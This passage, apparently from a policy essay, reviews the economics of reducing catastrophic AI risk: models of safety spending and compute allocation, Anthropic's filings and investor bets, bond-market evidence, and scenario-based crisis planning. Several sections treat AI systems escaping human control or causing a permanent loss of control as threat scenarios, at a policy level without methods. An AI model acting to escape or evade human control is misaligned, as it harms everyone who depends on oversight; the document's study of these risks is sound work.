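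One of the paper's supporting claims is also too strong. It reports that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption even at the AI researcher Yann LeCun's risk estimate, which is below 0.01%. But the calculation uses a risk of about 2%, which is the risk *if* an AI takeover happens, and the paper's own illustration of LeCun's view gives a takeover only a 1-in-200 chance. Including that chance lowers the planner's payment at 30% growth and a 3% discount rate from about 25% of consumption to about 0.14%, which is still about $80 a year for the average American.

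The results are also very sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the same paper, the planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction in exchange for the faster growth if every doubling of consumption adds the same wellbeing. With the somewhat faster loss of value that the paper considers realistic, the planner would accept only 0.28%, because wellbeing then has an upper limit and even enormous wealth can make up for only a very small risk of losing everything. Economists use individuals' ordinary choices about saving and risk to estimate how quickly consumption loses value, and the paper cautions that applying these estimates to extinction is untested.

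### A fixed sacrifice

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks how to get the most safety from a sacrifice that a regulator has already decided on. His model covers one AI company, which initially spends 50% of its computing power on improving its AI systems, 5% on making them safer and 45% on serving customers. The model covers 18 months, from when AI can automate coding until it outperforms the best human experts. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control.

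Gan takes his risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% throughout causes that loss and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 58%. Shifting more of the safety effort to the early months lowers it to 51% with the same loss of services. If the starting risk is 25%, this early effort lowers it to 14%.

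Gan also works out whether the computing power should come from customers or from research on more capable models. Taking it from customers reduces their services immediately. Taking it from research harms them later, because it delays both better models and the point when the company can turn its research computers over to customers. If customers could use those computers at once, the delay would be a large loss, and taking computing power from customers would do them less harm. If they could not, the company should slow its research as well. The answer also depends on the share of the company's computing power that research uses. Above about 64%, slowing research does less harm in either case, and Gan thinks at least one leading company, Anthropic, is probably above that share.

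The three models of the cost of safety answer different questions. Only Jones's calculates how much a government should spend. The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* works out the highest price worth paying for a perfect product, and Gan's regulator takes its budget as given. Jones and Gan both need to know how much a given effort would improve safety, and both rely on judgement to estimate it. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is his reading of another judgement by the AI Futures Project.

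### What is actually spent

Published figures for safety spending measure very different things. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that the world spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The same source estimates that in 2022 about 400 people worked on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both numbers have surely grown since. A separate estimate, that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, doesn't measure how much the research cost.

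According to the most recent figure, which Gan reports from Anthropic, about 6% of the company's research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. Anthropic labelled the work on a best-effort basis. The figure excludes salaries and the computers that serve customers, and the week may not have been typical.

Anthropic's safety research may have used roughly $240 million of computing power in the second quarter of 2026, or nearly $1 billion a year. According to Gan, the company's filing for a stock market listing shows that it spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter. The filing also shows that at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half of the year went to something other than paying customers. The estimate assumes that research accounted for 73% and that safety's 6% share of research computing held all quarter. The true amount could well be lower,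 because the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models. Even so, one company's safety computing in 2026 may have cost many times what the whole world spent on catastrophic AI risk in 2020.

Open Philanthropy's $336 million is a total over several years, so adding it to an annual figure would be misleading. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to use this computing power over four years, but later disbanded the team in charge. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

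All of these amounts are far below 1% of US GDP, or about $290 billion a year. Even a hundred times the 2020 estimate of total safety spending would be only $5 billion, less than 2% of that. A government could therefore multiply present spending and still be far below the amounts in Jones's table, though the gap doesn't by itself show that 1% of GDP is the right amount to spend.

A modest increase is also much easier to justify. An extra $1 billion a year for ten years would cost each American about $30 in total. At $10 million a life, that is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.0003 percentage points, or about one part in 3,400 of a 1% risk. A few useful discoveries about how to test models might achieve this. Jones's formula makes it look harder because, in the formula, the first billion dollars reduces risk hardly any more than the hundredth. If researchers can pick the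 most promising projects first, the first billion should reduce risk much more.

### Does the price of a life apply to extinction?

The $10 million figure comes largely from studies of small risks, such as those measuring the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. For a 1% risk of death, the same price comes to $100,000, which is more than a year's income. For a 50% risk, it would come to $5 million, which hardly anyone could pay. Jones's model allows for this by making each dollar more valuable as consumption falls, but the simple calculation that gives $100,000 does not.

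The method's estimate could also be too low, because it treats a 1% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 1% of people. For the United States, both come to about 3.4 million expected deaths. But if 1% of people died, the other 99% could raise children and rebuild, which nobody could do after extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that natural selection should have made people more cautious about shared risks than about private ones, because a person's children may survive a private danger but are also threatened by a shared one. If so, the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs understates what people would pay to avoid extinction.

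The same method would also put a lower price on the lives of people in poor countries, because they can pay less for safety, even though an AI catastrophe would be just as likely to kill them. A calculation for the United States alone leaves out about 96% of the people at risk. Including them would considerably raise the value of a global safety programme, even at lower prices per life, and other countries could share the cost.

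### Can money buy safety if nobody knows how?

The benefits of funding work to control future AI are hard to estimate because the money mainly pays people to look for methods, and they may not find any. Road engineers, by contrast, know roughly how many deaths a new barrier will prevent.

Spending on safety research can even increase risk. Gan considers a special case in which nobody learns anything from such research. If a company moves computing power to it from research on more capable models, progress slows down and the company spends longer with each dangerous model without getting better at controlling it. If merely running such models carries some risk, the total risk goes up. In Gan's baseline, however, companies learn only half of what they know about safety without dedicated computing power, for instance by studying models already in use.

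Gan also tests thirteen different assumptions about how safety research works. The regulator has to fix the division of computing power before finding out which is true. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also make models more capable, not knowing raises the risk by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with the best fixed division for someone who knew the truth. In the other three, it raises the risk by up to 5.9 points when customers can use all the computing power that becomes free. The regulator would therefore benefit more from learning whether safety research speeds up AI progress than from learning exactly how productive it is.

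But a good division of effort may still leave people in great danger. Under Gan's chosen rule, the probability of catastrophe is 98% when research is unproductive and knowledge loses value as models improve. It is 99% if the danger continues at full strength after the 18 months. In these cases, the regulator's ignorance does little harm only because even a fully informed regulator could not have done much better.

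This uncertainty is a reason to spend in stages. A government could pay for several lines of research, see which ones lower the risk in tests, and expand those. Spending 5% of GDP on a field with no proven methods would be hard to defend, but a few billion dollars of research could show whether larger sums would be useful.

### Now or later

In Gan's model, it is much better to spend on safety early, because a discovery protects against every danger that comes after it. Early spending also takes less away from customers, since the models they would have used are weaker. In the best plan he found, safety's share of computing power starts at more than a third and falls to its minimum of 5% by the time models are halfway to the final level of capability.

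This could change if safety research became much more productive as models improved. Researchers might need to study advanced models to learn anything useful about them, or they might use advanced models to do the research. In Gan's baseline, safety's share should never grow relative to customers' unless productivity rises more than 3.2-fold over the 18 months, and even that might not be enough.

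In earlier economic models, including one Jones published in 2016, the best level of safety spending rises over time. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so a larger share of their effort should go to safety. Gan gets the opposite result partly because his regulator values customers' services equally at every date, and partly because the danger in his baseline ends after 18 months, so late discoveries have little left to protect. He also assumes that learning depends on the *share* of computing power that goes to safety, not the amount. If the amount mattered, waiting for more computers would be more attractive.

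His advice is for a company in the middle of a rapid advance, so it doesn't settle whether a government should spend its money this year or in ten years. The best reason to start early is probably that experienced researchers take years to train, while computers can be bought within months. A government that waited for a crisis might find nobody to hire. The best reason to hold some money back is that research on present systems may be irrelevant to later ones. A government can do both by paying for training and basic research now and keeping a reserve for methods that are later shown to work.

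### Splitting a budget between two harms

Most funders must divide a fixed budget between near-certain harms and hypothetical ones, rather than choose a share of GDP to spend. Suppose a near-certain harm has a probability of 0.95 and would cause a loss of 100, and a hypothetical harm has a probability of 0.05 and would cause a loss of 1,000. The expected losses are 95 and 50.

If each extra dollar did as much good as the one before, the whole budget should go to the near-certain harm. Usually the first dollars do the most good, because they pay for the best projects. A common way to represent this is to make the benefit grow with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling of the money adds the same amount. The benefit of spending an amount *x* on a harm is then

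*k* × *p* × *L* × ln *x*,

where *p* is its probability, *L* is the loss, and *k* is tractability, meaning how readily the problem responds to money. One more dollar adds *k* × *p* × *L* / *x*. A funder gets the most from the budget when the last dollar does equal good on both harms, which happens when spending is proportional to *k* × *p* × *L*. If both harms are equally tractable, spending is simply proportional to the expected losses, so the near-certain harm gets 95 ÷ (95 + 50), or about 66%.

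| Probability of the hypothetical harm | Its expected loss | Share for the near-certain harm | Share for the hypothetical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 16% | 84% |

The hypothetical harm gets about a third of the money even though it will probably never happen. The split depends heavily on the harm's probability, and informed people's estimates of that probability for AI differ by more than the hundredfold range in this table.

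Tractability matters as much as probability. If work on the hypothetical harm is only a tenth as effective, its share falls from 34% to 5%, the same as if the harm were ten times less likely. A funder who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely but doubts that present research can prevent it may therefore choose the same budget as one who thinks the catastrophe is very unlikely but the research is highly effective.

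With the logarithmic formula, every harm gets some money, because the first dollar spent on a neglected problem is enormously valuable. This is unrealistic for a problem nobody knows how to work on. In Jones's formula, the first dollar has only a limited effect, so the best amount to spend can be zero.

The shares apply to everyone's combined spending, so a single funder should account for what others already spend. Suppose governments spend 60 on the near-certain harm and nothing on the hypothetical one, and a foundation has 100 to give. About 105 of the combined 160 should go to the near-certain harm and 55 to the hypothetical one, so the foundation should give 45 to the first and 55 to the second, even though the near-certain harm has almost twice the expected loss.

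## What do private bets on future AI show?

Private companies are betting far more on future AI than any government or foundation spends on reducing its risks. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft expect their capital spending in 2026 to total between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they forecast about $640 billion. Most of the money buys chips and data centres.

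Some of this spending might pay off even if AI never improved again, so its size doesn't necessarily show that companies expect much more capable AI soon. This weakens the argument that legislators should expect such AI because companies with good inside information are spending so much.

### How much could present products repay?

By a rough estimate, the growth in Amazon's cloud revenue would cover its investment if the equipment lasts five years. Revenue at its cloud computing division, AWS, reached $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39% from a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. That is an increase of about $13 billion, or $52 billion at an annual rate. Amazon expects to invest $220 billion this year, or $44 billion a year when spread over five years. That would leave $8 billion a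 year of the added revenue for electricity, staff and profit.

This estimate is crude because some of the money goes on warehouses, AWS also sells ordinary computing, and much of the new equipment is not running yet. But it suggests that present products could repay a large part of the spending if demand holds up. Meanwhile, capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta exceeded the cash from their operations by about $45 billion in the third quarter, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over.

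The AI developers' own revenue is harder to check. OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, so outsiders know its revenue only from its own statements and press reports. Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that its revenue was $4.59 billion in all of 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third, though quarterly figures like these are normally unaudited.

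Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to computing capacity that the company rented at short notice. (The net loss for the first nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but most of that is an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did.)

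Customers have paid for most of what Anthropic has spent so far. The company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held almost $132 billion, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it has also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

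At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be about $90 billion a year, a third more than that revenue, before any staff costs. New customers for existing models might be enough to close this gap, since revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, though growth had slowed from 144% in the second.

Investors who bought Anthropic shares at $83 in November 2026 were betting on much more growth. That price values the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. That capability is still hypothetical. Even sales of present models depend partly on future ones, because customers can switch to a rival whose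 next model is better. So nobody can say exactly how much of the spending depends on capabilities that do not exist.

### A bet that will probably lose

Suppose an investor spends $100 billion on data centres for a capability that no system has yet. If the capability arrives, the investor gets back $800 billion, and otherwise nothing. Ignoring the time value of money (a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in ten years), the bet breaks even when the probability of success *p* satisfies

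*p* × $800 billion = $100 billion,

so *p* is 12.5%. An investor who puts the chance at 20% expects to get back $160 billion on average, a profit of $60 billion, and also expects to lose everything four times out of five. A rational investor can therefore fund a capability that probably won't arrive.

Outsiders can infer from the investor's spending only that the investor thinks the chance is above the break-even point. That point depends on the size of the prize, which outsiders rarely know, and on what the investor can recover if the capability never comes. Data centres built for future models can run present ones, so the last column of the table shows the case where existing products would earn back $60 billion of the $100 billion.

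| Return if the capability arrives | Break-even chance if failure returns nothing | Break-even chance if failure returns $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 50% | 29% |
| $800 billion | 12.5% | 5.4% |
| $2 trillion | 5% | 2.1% |

An investment is weaker evidence about future AI products when present products can repay more of it. If AWS's growth is a fair guide, the right-hand column is closer to Amazon's position than the middle one.

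Companies may also invest to protect the business they already have. According to Finance.ua, Alphabet's managers admit that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet bring in as much advertising money as ordinary search links. Alphabet could still be right to spend heavily on them if a rival's chatbot would otherwise take its search business. Investors can also be wrong, as AI experts have often been in their forecasts.

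### Evidence from interest rates

Bond prices might be better evidence than any one company's spending, because they combine the views of many investors, most of whom have no AI product to sell. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if these investors expected AI either to speed up growth enormously or to cause extinction. People who expect to be much richer or dead in thirty years have little or no reason to save for that date. They would lend less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend.

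To see how large the effect could be, suppose a bond pays $100, after inflation, in thirty years. Let *p* be the probability that by then its owner will be dead, or so rich that $100 makes no difference. The bond is worth 1 − *p* times what it would otherwise be, and the lower price raises its yearly return by about −ln(1 − *p*) ÷ 30.

| Probability of extinction or extreme wealth within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
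|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 25% | 0.96 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |

In the post on which the paper is based, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. Low rates are evidence that investors do not regard a transformation as likely. But as the table shows, a 1% chance of extinction, the figure Jones uses in his spending model, would hardly affect rates, so low rates do not rule out that investors believe in a risk of that size.

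Another test of the theory is how interest rates move around news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at the major models released in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, the returns investors get from holding bonds, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. They fell for ordinary US government bonds, inflation-protected ones and corporate bonds. The revised version (2026) covers 30 releases by four companies up to December 2025 and finds the same pattern in government bonds.

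Chow and colleagues' theory predicts a rise, not a fall, if new models make people expect extinction or faster growth. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls the fall a puzzle. According to thetwocents in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the usual interpretation is that investors lowered their expectations of growth. But the falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress, judging by a crowdsourced forecast, and it would be odd if impressive models made investors more pessimistic about growth. Thirty releases is also a small sample, although Andrews and Farboodi used statistical tests designed for small samples, and many other things can move bond prices in the weeks after each release.

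The theory that expecting transformative AI raises interest rates may be wrong. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, who models an economy in which AI can automate most human labour and people differ in their circumstances. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. One possible reason is that workers who fear for their wages would want safe savings. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), used different assumptions and found that expecting transformative AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough.

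Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth meant medical treatments that nobody can buy today, for example, people might save more to afford them later. People who feared extinction might also refuse to run up debts, because they would be ruined if humanity survived.

If the same belief about AI can push interest rates up or down, we cannot infer that belief from rates. Andrews and Farboodi conclude only that investors "may take seriously" the possibility that AI will transform the economy. Their results are fairly good evidence that bond investors react to new AI models, but poor evidence about what those investors expect.

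### What Anthropic told its investors

Share prices are even weaker evidence of the danger of extinction. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Every other investment would be worthless too, so even an investor who thinks extinction fairly likely has no financial reason to avoid AI companies.

Anthropic warned investors about the dangers of advanced AI in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted on 26 October. A company must file this document before it sells shares to the US public. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages are about risks. Anthropic writes that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also acknowledges that AI might progress "beyond our ability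 to evaluate and safeguard new models" now that its models contribute to its research.

These statements are weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. US law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list many. Lawyers have good reason to include even remote dangers, because shareholders may sue over one the company left out. Still, SpaceX, which also develops AI, listed its risks in only 38 pages, so the law did not dictate the length of Anthropic's list.

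In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He meant the breakdown of social systems and severe misuse as well as threats to human existence. The prospectus, thezvi complains, mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. If so, investors received a milder warning than Amodei had given the public.

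Despite the warning, investors bought a record $81.3 billion of shares, at a price above the range that Anthropic had first proposed. They could still have believed the warning, because a catastrophe would affect everyone, whether or not they owned shares, but only shareholders would get the profits.

### If investors can act on it, should legislators?

People who want stricter rules sometimes argue that AI companies are inconsistent, because a future capability certain enough to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars is also certain enough to justify a law.

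The argument is right about the probability of the capability. A company that sells shares on the strength of recursive self-improvement can't then tell a legislature that the idea is too speculative to discuss. But while an investor has to establish only that the capability is likely enough and that the company would profit from it, a legislator also has to establish that it would cause serious harm and that the proposed law would make it safer with acceptable drawbacks.

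Suppose an investor and a legislator both think there is a 20% chance that an AI capability will arrive, which is high enough to make the investor's $100 billion bet a good one. The legislator is considering a law that costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If the capability would bring a 5% chance of that disaster, the law is worth 0.2 × 0.05 × ½ × $1 trillion = $5 billion, which is less than it costs. If the capability would bring a 20% chance, the law is worth $20 billion and should pass. The investment is equally sensible in both cases, so the legislator cannot use it to work out how likely the disaster is.

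Conversely, someone who gives the capability only a 5% chance can call the investment foolish, because it would return $40 billion on average, and still support an inexpensive law against a severe harm. A person can consistently believe that AI is a financial bubble and that governments should prepare for what the companies are trying to build.

A stronger argument for regulation is that investors do not bear all of the losses. The investor who sees a 20% chance of success expects a profit of $60 billion. Suppose success also brings a 5% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is 0.2 × 0.05 × $10 trillion = $100 billion. The bet is still good for the investor, but it is an expected net loss for the world unless the expected benefits to other people, such as better medicine, are at least $40 billion.

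One remedy is to make companies pay for the damage. The Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times argues against panic but calls on Congress to clarify who is liable when a model harms outsiders, and to require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities confidentially. Liability would work well for moderate losses, but a $10 trillion loss would be more than six times what Anthropic was worth at its offer price, and shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its insurance may be inadequate, according to CBS News. The prospect of paying damages is therefore too weak an incentive to prevent the largest disasters, which strengthens the case for preventing them by law.

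The rest of the world also never agreed to take on the risk, whereas investors could read 93 pages of warnings and decide not to invest. Anthropic tries to address this partly through its legal form. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of its directors. But the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and the public doesn't elect them or the trust's members.

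A law also binds people who never agreed to it, including patients who would have gained from faster progress, so concerns about consent do not by themselves justify regulation. Companies could appeal to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments need a better justification than private decision-makers do. But this reply is weaker the more a project endangers outsiders, and Anthropic itself has warned of existential risk.

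### Checking what a test result supports

Investors and legislators rely on developers' claims about what AI can already do. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose asking three questions before investing or legislating based on such a claim: what exactly is the developer claiming, what did the developer test, and does the test support the claim?

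How well a test result supports a claim depends on whether the claim is about something people can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. A high score on a mathematics test is good evidence that a model can be used as a calculator, but much weaker evidence that it is intelligent. For abstract claims, Salaudeen and colleagues would also check whether the test covers all the relevant cases, agrees with other established measures, measures the quality in question and holds up in other settings. They would also consider the consequences of relying on the result.

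Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives less support to the claim that the model can answer such questions in specialised sciences generally, because the test leaves out fields like medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. The claim that the model can reason like a graduate in any field is largely unsupported.

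The same questions apply to Anthropic's statement, reported by Financial Express, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. This figure measures who wrote the code, so it is weak evidence that Claude has the research judgement needed to design its own successor.

Salaudeen and colleagues want governments to require developers to explain which claims their tests support, and why, before an AI system is used in a critical field such as healthcare. They point out that the EU's AI Act already uses test results to classify models by risk. A poor test could therefore lead officials to trust an unsafe system or restrict a safe one.

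These checks work only for existing models, but they still help with forecasts of hypothetical capabilities, which usually start from what present models can do. For example, a forecast that AI will soon do the work of a research chemist should not rest on GPQA scores alone, however fast they have risen.

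## Can decisions be made well without an agreed forecast?

People who examine the same evidence still disagree about what AI will be able to do in five years, and governments can't put off every decision until the disagreement is resolved. They can look for robust measures, which do acceptably well across very different futures. They can also make if-then commitments, which are promises made now to take a stated step if a stated capability appears, whenever that happens. Leading AI companies have made several such commitments since 2023, and in 2025 their models began to trigger them.

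### Preparing for many emergencies at once

Planning for the single most likely future can fail even when the forecast is nearly right. From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic was at the top of the British government's register of national risks. The pandemic that came was Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread, and the influenza plans had not allowed for that. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that governments should stop ranking AI risks by likelihood and instead ask what they would need to be able to do in many different emergencies, as American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already do.

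The method starts with a list of imagined emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes: AI systems escaping human control, a small group using AI to seize power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class, they choose three features, each with two possible values, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the features are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether it acts without a person's approval.

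They then rate what a government could do in each scenario, such as cutting off a model that is in use. (They call these government abilities "capabilities", as defence planners do. "Measures" avoids confusion with what AI systems can do.) Each measure gets four of the ratings below, and each scenario gets the fifth:

- *A* is 1 if the scenario creates a need for the measure, and 0 if it doesn't.
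- *N* is 1 if the response would fail without the measure and nothing could realistically replace it, and 0 otherwise.
- *E* is the measure's effectiveness, from 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis).
- *X* is the harm the measure itself does, from 1 (it costs only money and effort) to 3 (the harm lasts for years afterwards, or falls on people who were in little danger).
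- *S* is the severity of the scenario: 1 for a national emergency, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for an existential one.

From these ratings they calculate two scores for a measure *c*:

no-regret(*c*) = |{*s* : *A* = 1 ∧ *E* ≥ 2 ∧ *X* ≤ 2}|

insurance(*c*) = |{*s* : *N* = 1 ∧ *E* ≥ 2 ∧ *S* ≥ 2}|

Here *s* is a scenario, ∧ means "and", and the vertical bars mean the number of scenarios that meet the conditions in braces. The no-regret score is the number of scenarios in which a measure is needed, helps and does no severe harm. The insurance score is the number of global or existential catastrophes in which it helps and nothing else would be enough. The table shows both scores for three measures in three futures, using invented ratings. *A* is 1 where a measure has ratings.

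| Measure | Hospital hacking (*S* = 1) | Engineered pandemic (*S* = 2) | Runaway AI system (*S* = 3) | No-regret score | Insurance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency for AI emergencies | *N* = 0, *E* = 2, *X* = 1 | *N* = 0, *E* = 2, *X* = 1 | *N* = 0, *E* = 2, *X* = 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Reserve vaccine factories | not needed | *N* = 1, *E* = 3, *X* = 1 | not needed | 1 | 1 |
| Power to shut down data centres | *N* = 0, *E* = 2, *X* = 3 | not needed | *N* = 1, *E* = 3, *X* = 2 | 1 | 1 |

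The lead agency helps in all three futures and does little harm, so it has the best no-regret score. Its insurance score is zero because, on these ratings, officials could improvise the coordination. Shutting down data centres would slow the hackers but also cut off thousands of uninvolved businesses, so it counts towards the no-regret score only when an AI system is out of control. A government that wanted insurance only against existential disasters would require *S* = 3, as Mengesha and colleagues do in one version of the score, and only the shutdown power would qualify. The insurance score leaves out *X*, so a measure can score well even if it causes severe harm.

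Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 measures on their list. Most ways of scoring gave nearly the same ranking, with putting institutions in charge and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If a larger trial confirmed this, governments could start on those measures without agreeing on any probabilities. But a measure that is useful in nearly all scenarios may change the course of a crisis in very few. When the researchers counted only measures that could do so (*E* = 3), putting institutions in charge passed in 4% of scenarios, and the best measure, cutting off models in use, passed in 32%. They stress that these numbers are only illustrative, because at most two people rated each measure.

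The trial also revealed a problem with scoring measures one at a time. In some scenarios where people lose control of AI, up to 12 of the 13 measures were necessary together, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing. A government that funded only the six highest-scoring measures might gain very little.

Leaving out probabilities doesn't make the method neutral, either. Every scenario counts equally, so the choice of scenarios has the same effect as a forecast. Adding three more hacking scenarios to the table, with the same ratings, would raise the lead agency's no-regret score from 3 to 6 and leave the others at 1. Something similar happened in the United States, where 12 of the 15 official emergency planning scenarios were about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues limited the problem by fixing the features in advance, but when several scenarios fitted the same combination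 of features, they chose the more severe one. Few of their scenarios fit "Slow Burn", one of five possible worlds of 2030 described by the British government. Someone who expects that world could fairly object that the method assumes a different future, when it was supposed to leave that question open.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests preferring hard scenarios anyway, because plans for them often produce tools that also work in easier ones. Like Mengesha and colleagues, it compares AI with defence, where planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on how likely it is. It also recommends that governments base safety rules on what models can do, base help for workers on observed job losses, and fund innovation whatever the forecast. It concedes that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, much of this preparation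 may come too late.

### Imagined disasters with a price

A list of futures leaves out anything nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those known to "God alone". They want an agency to keep imagining new disasters by writing detailed stories about them, and they want insurers to estimate what each would cost.

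Their model is an exercise that the US government's terrorism insurance programme set for insurers. In the scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta on a September morning in 2023 and scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres north-east. Insurers had to estimate the property damage, lost business and medical claims of workers in the area. No such attack had ever happened, but the scenario was detailed enough for them to make these estimates.

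For AI, the agency would write a story of this kind and ask people experienced in insurance to estimate how often such an event might occur and how much it would cost. The agency would combine their answers with evidence from real events, publish the result and start on another story. In the simplest version of the calculation, the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ, where λ is the average number of events a year and ξ is the average loss from each. An event expected once in a thousand years that would cost $50 billion has an expected loss of 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the estimators to work independently. They expect the exercise to raise some new fears but also to calm others, because an implausible story looks weaker once somebody has to spell out every step.

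The Atlanta exercise is a good precedent for estimating losses but not probabilities, because the insurers did not have to say how likely the bomb was. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask for probabilities, but underwriters have no more past cases of AI catastrophe to work from than anyone else. A scenario as detailed as a bomb on that corner at that hour also has practically no chance of happening, so a probability is useful only if it covers all similar attacks, and somebody has to decide which attacks are similar. The proposal would be most useful for finding out which disasters would cost more than companies and insurers could pay, which does not require estimating probabilities.

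### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy, argue for a set of robust measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people need time to turn new methods into products and then reorganize their work around them. They call this their median forecast and admit it could be wrong.

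Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than on restricting access to powerful models. Such restrictions are hard to enforce once training a capable model becomes cheap. They also leave everyone dependent on a few companies' models, so one flaw can do damage everywhere. Defences closer to the harm don't have these drawbacks. For example, a laboratory that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply parts of a dangerous virus, whether the customer learned about it from an open model, a secret one or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, and laws that generate evidence would help achieve it. They argue that drastic restrictions would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

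Computer security offers some recent support for resilience. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI is uncovering problems on this scale across the industry. Defenders can evidently use the same capability as attackers, but a company with Anthropic's money and models can repair its systems much faster than a hospital.

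The main objection to resilience is that a measure that does no harm if the risk is low may be too weak if the risk is high. Suppose AI is either safe or will cause a loss of 1,000. Resilience would cost 10 and prevent 20% of the loss, while strict limits on AI would cost 200 and prevent 90%. The table shows the total cost in each case.

| Measure | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 10 | 810 |
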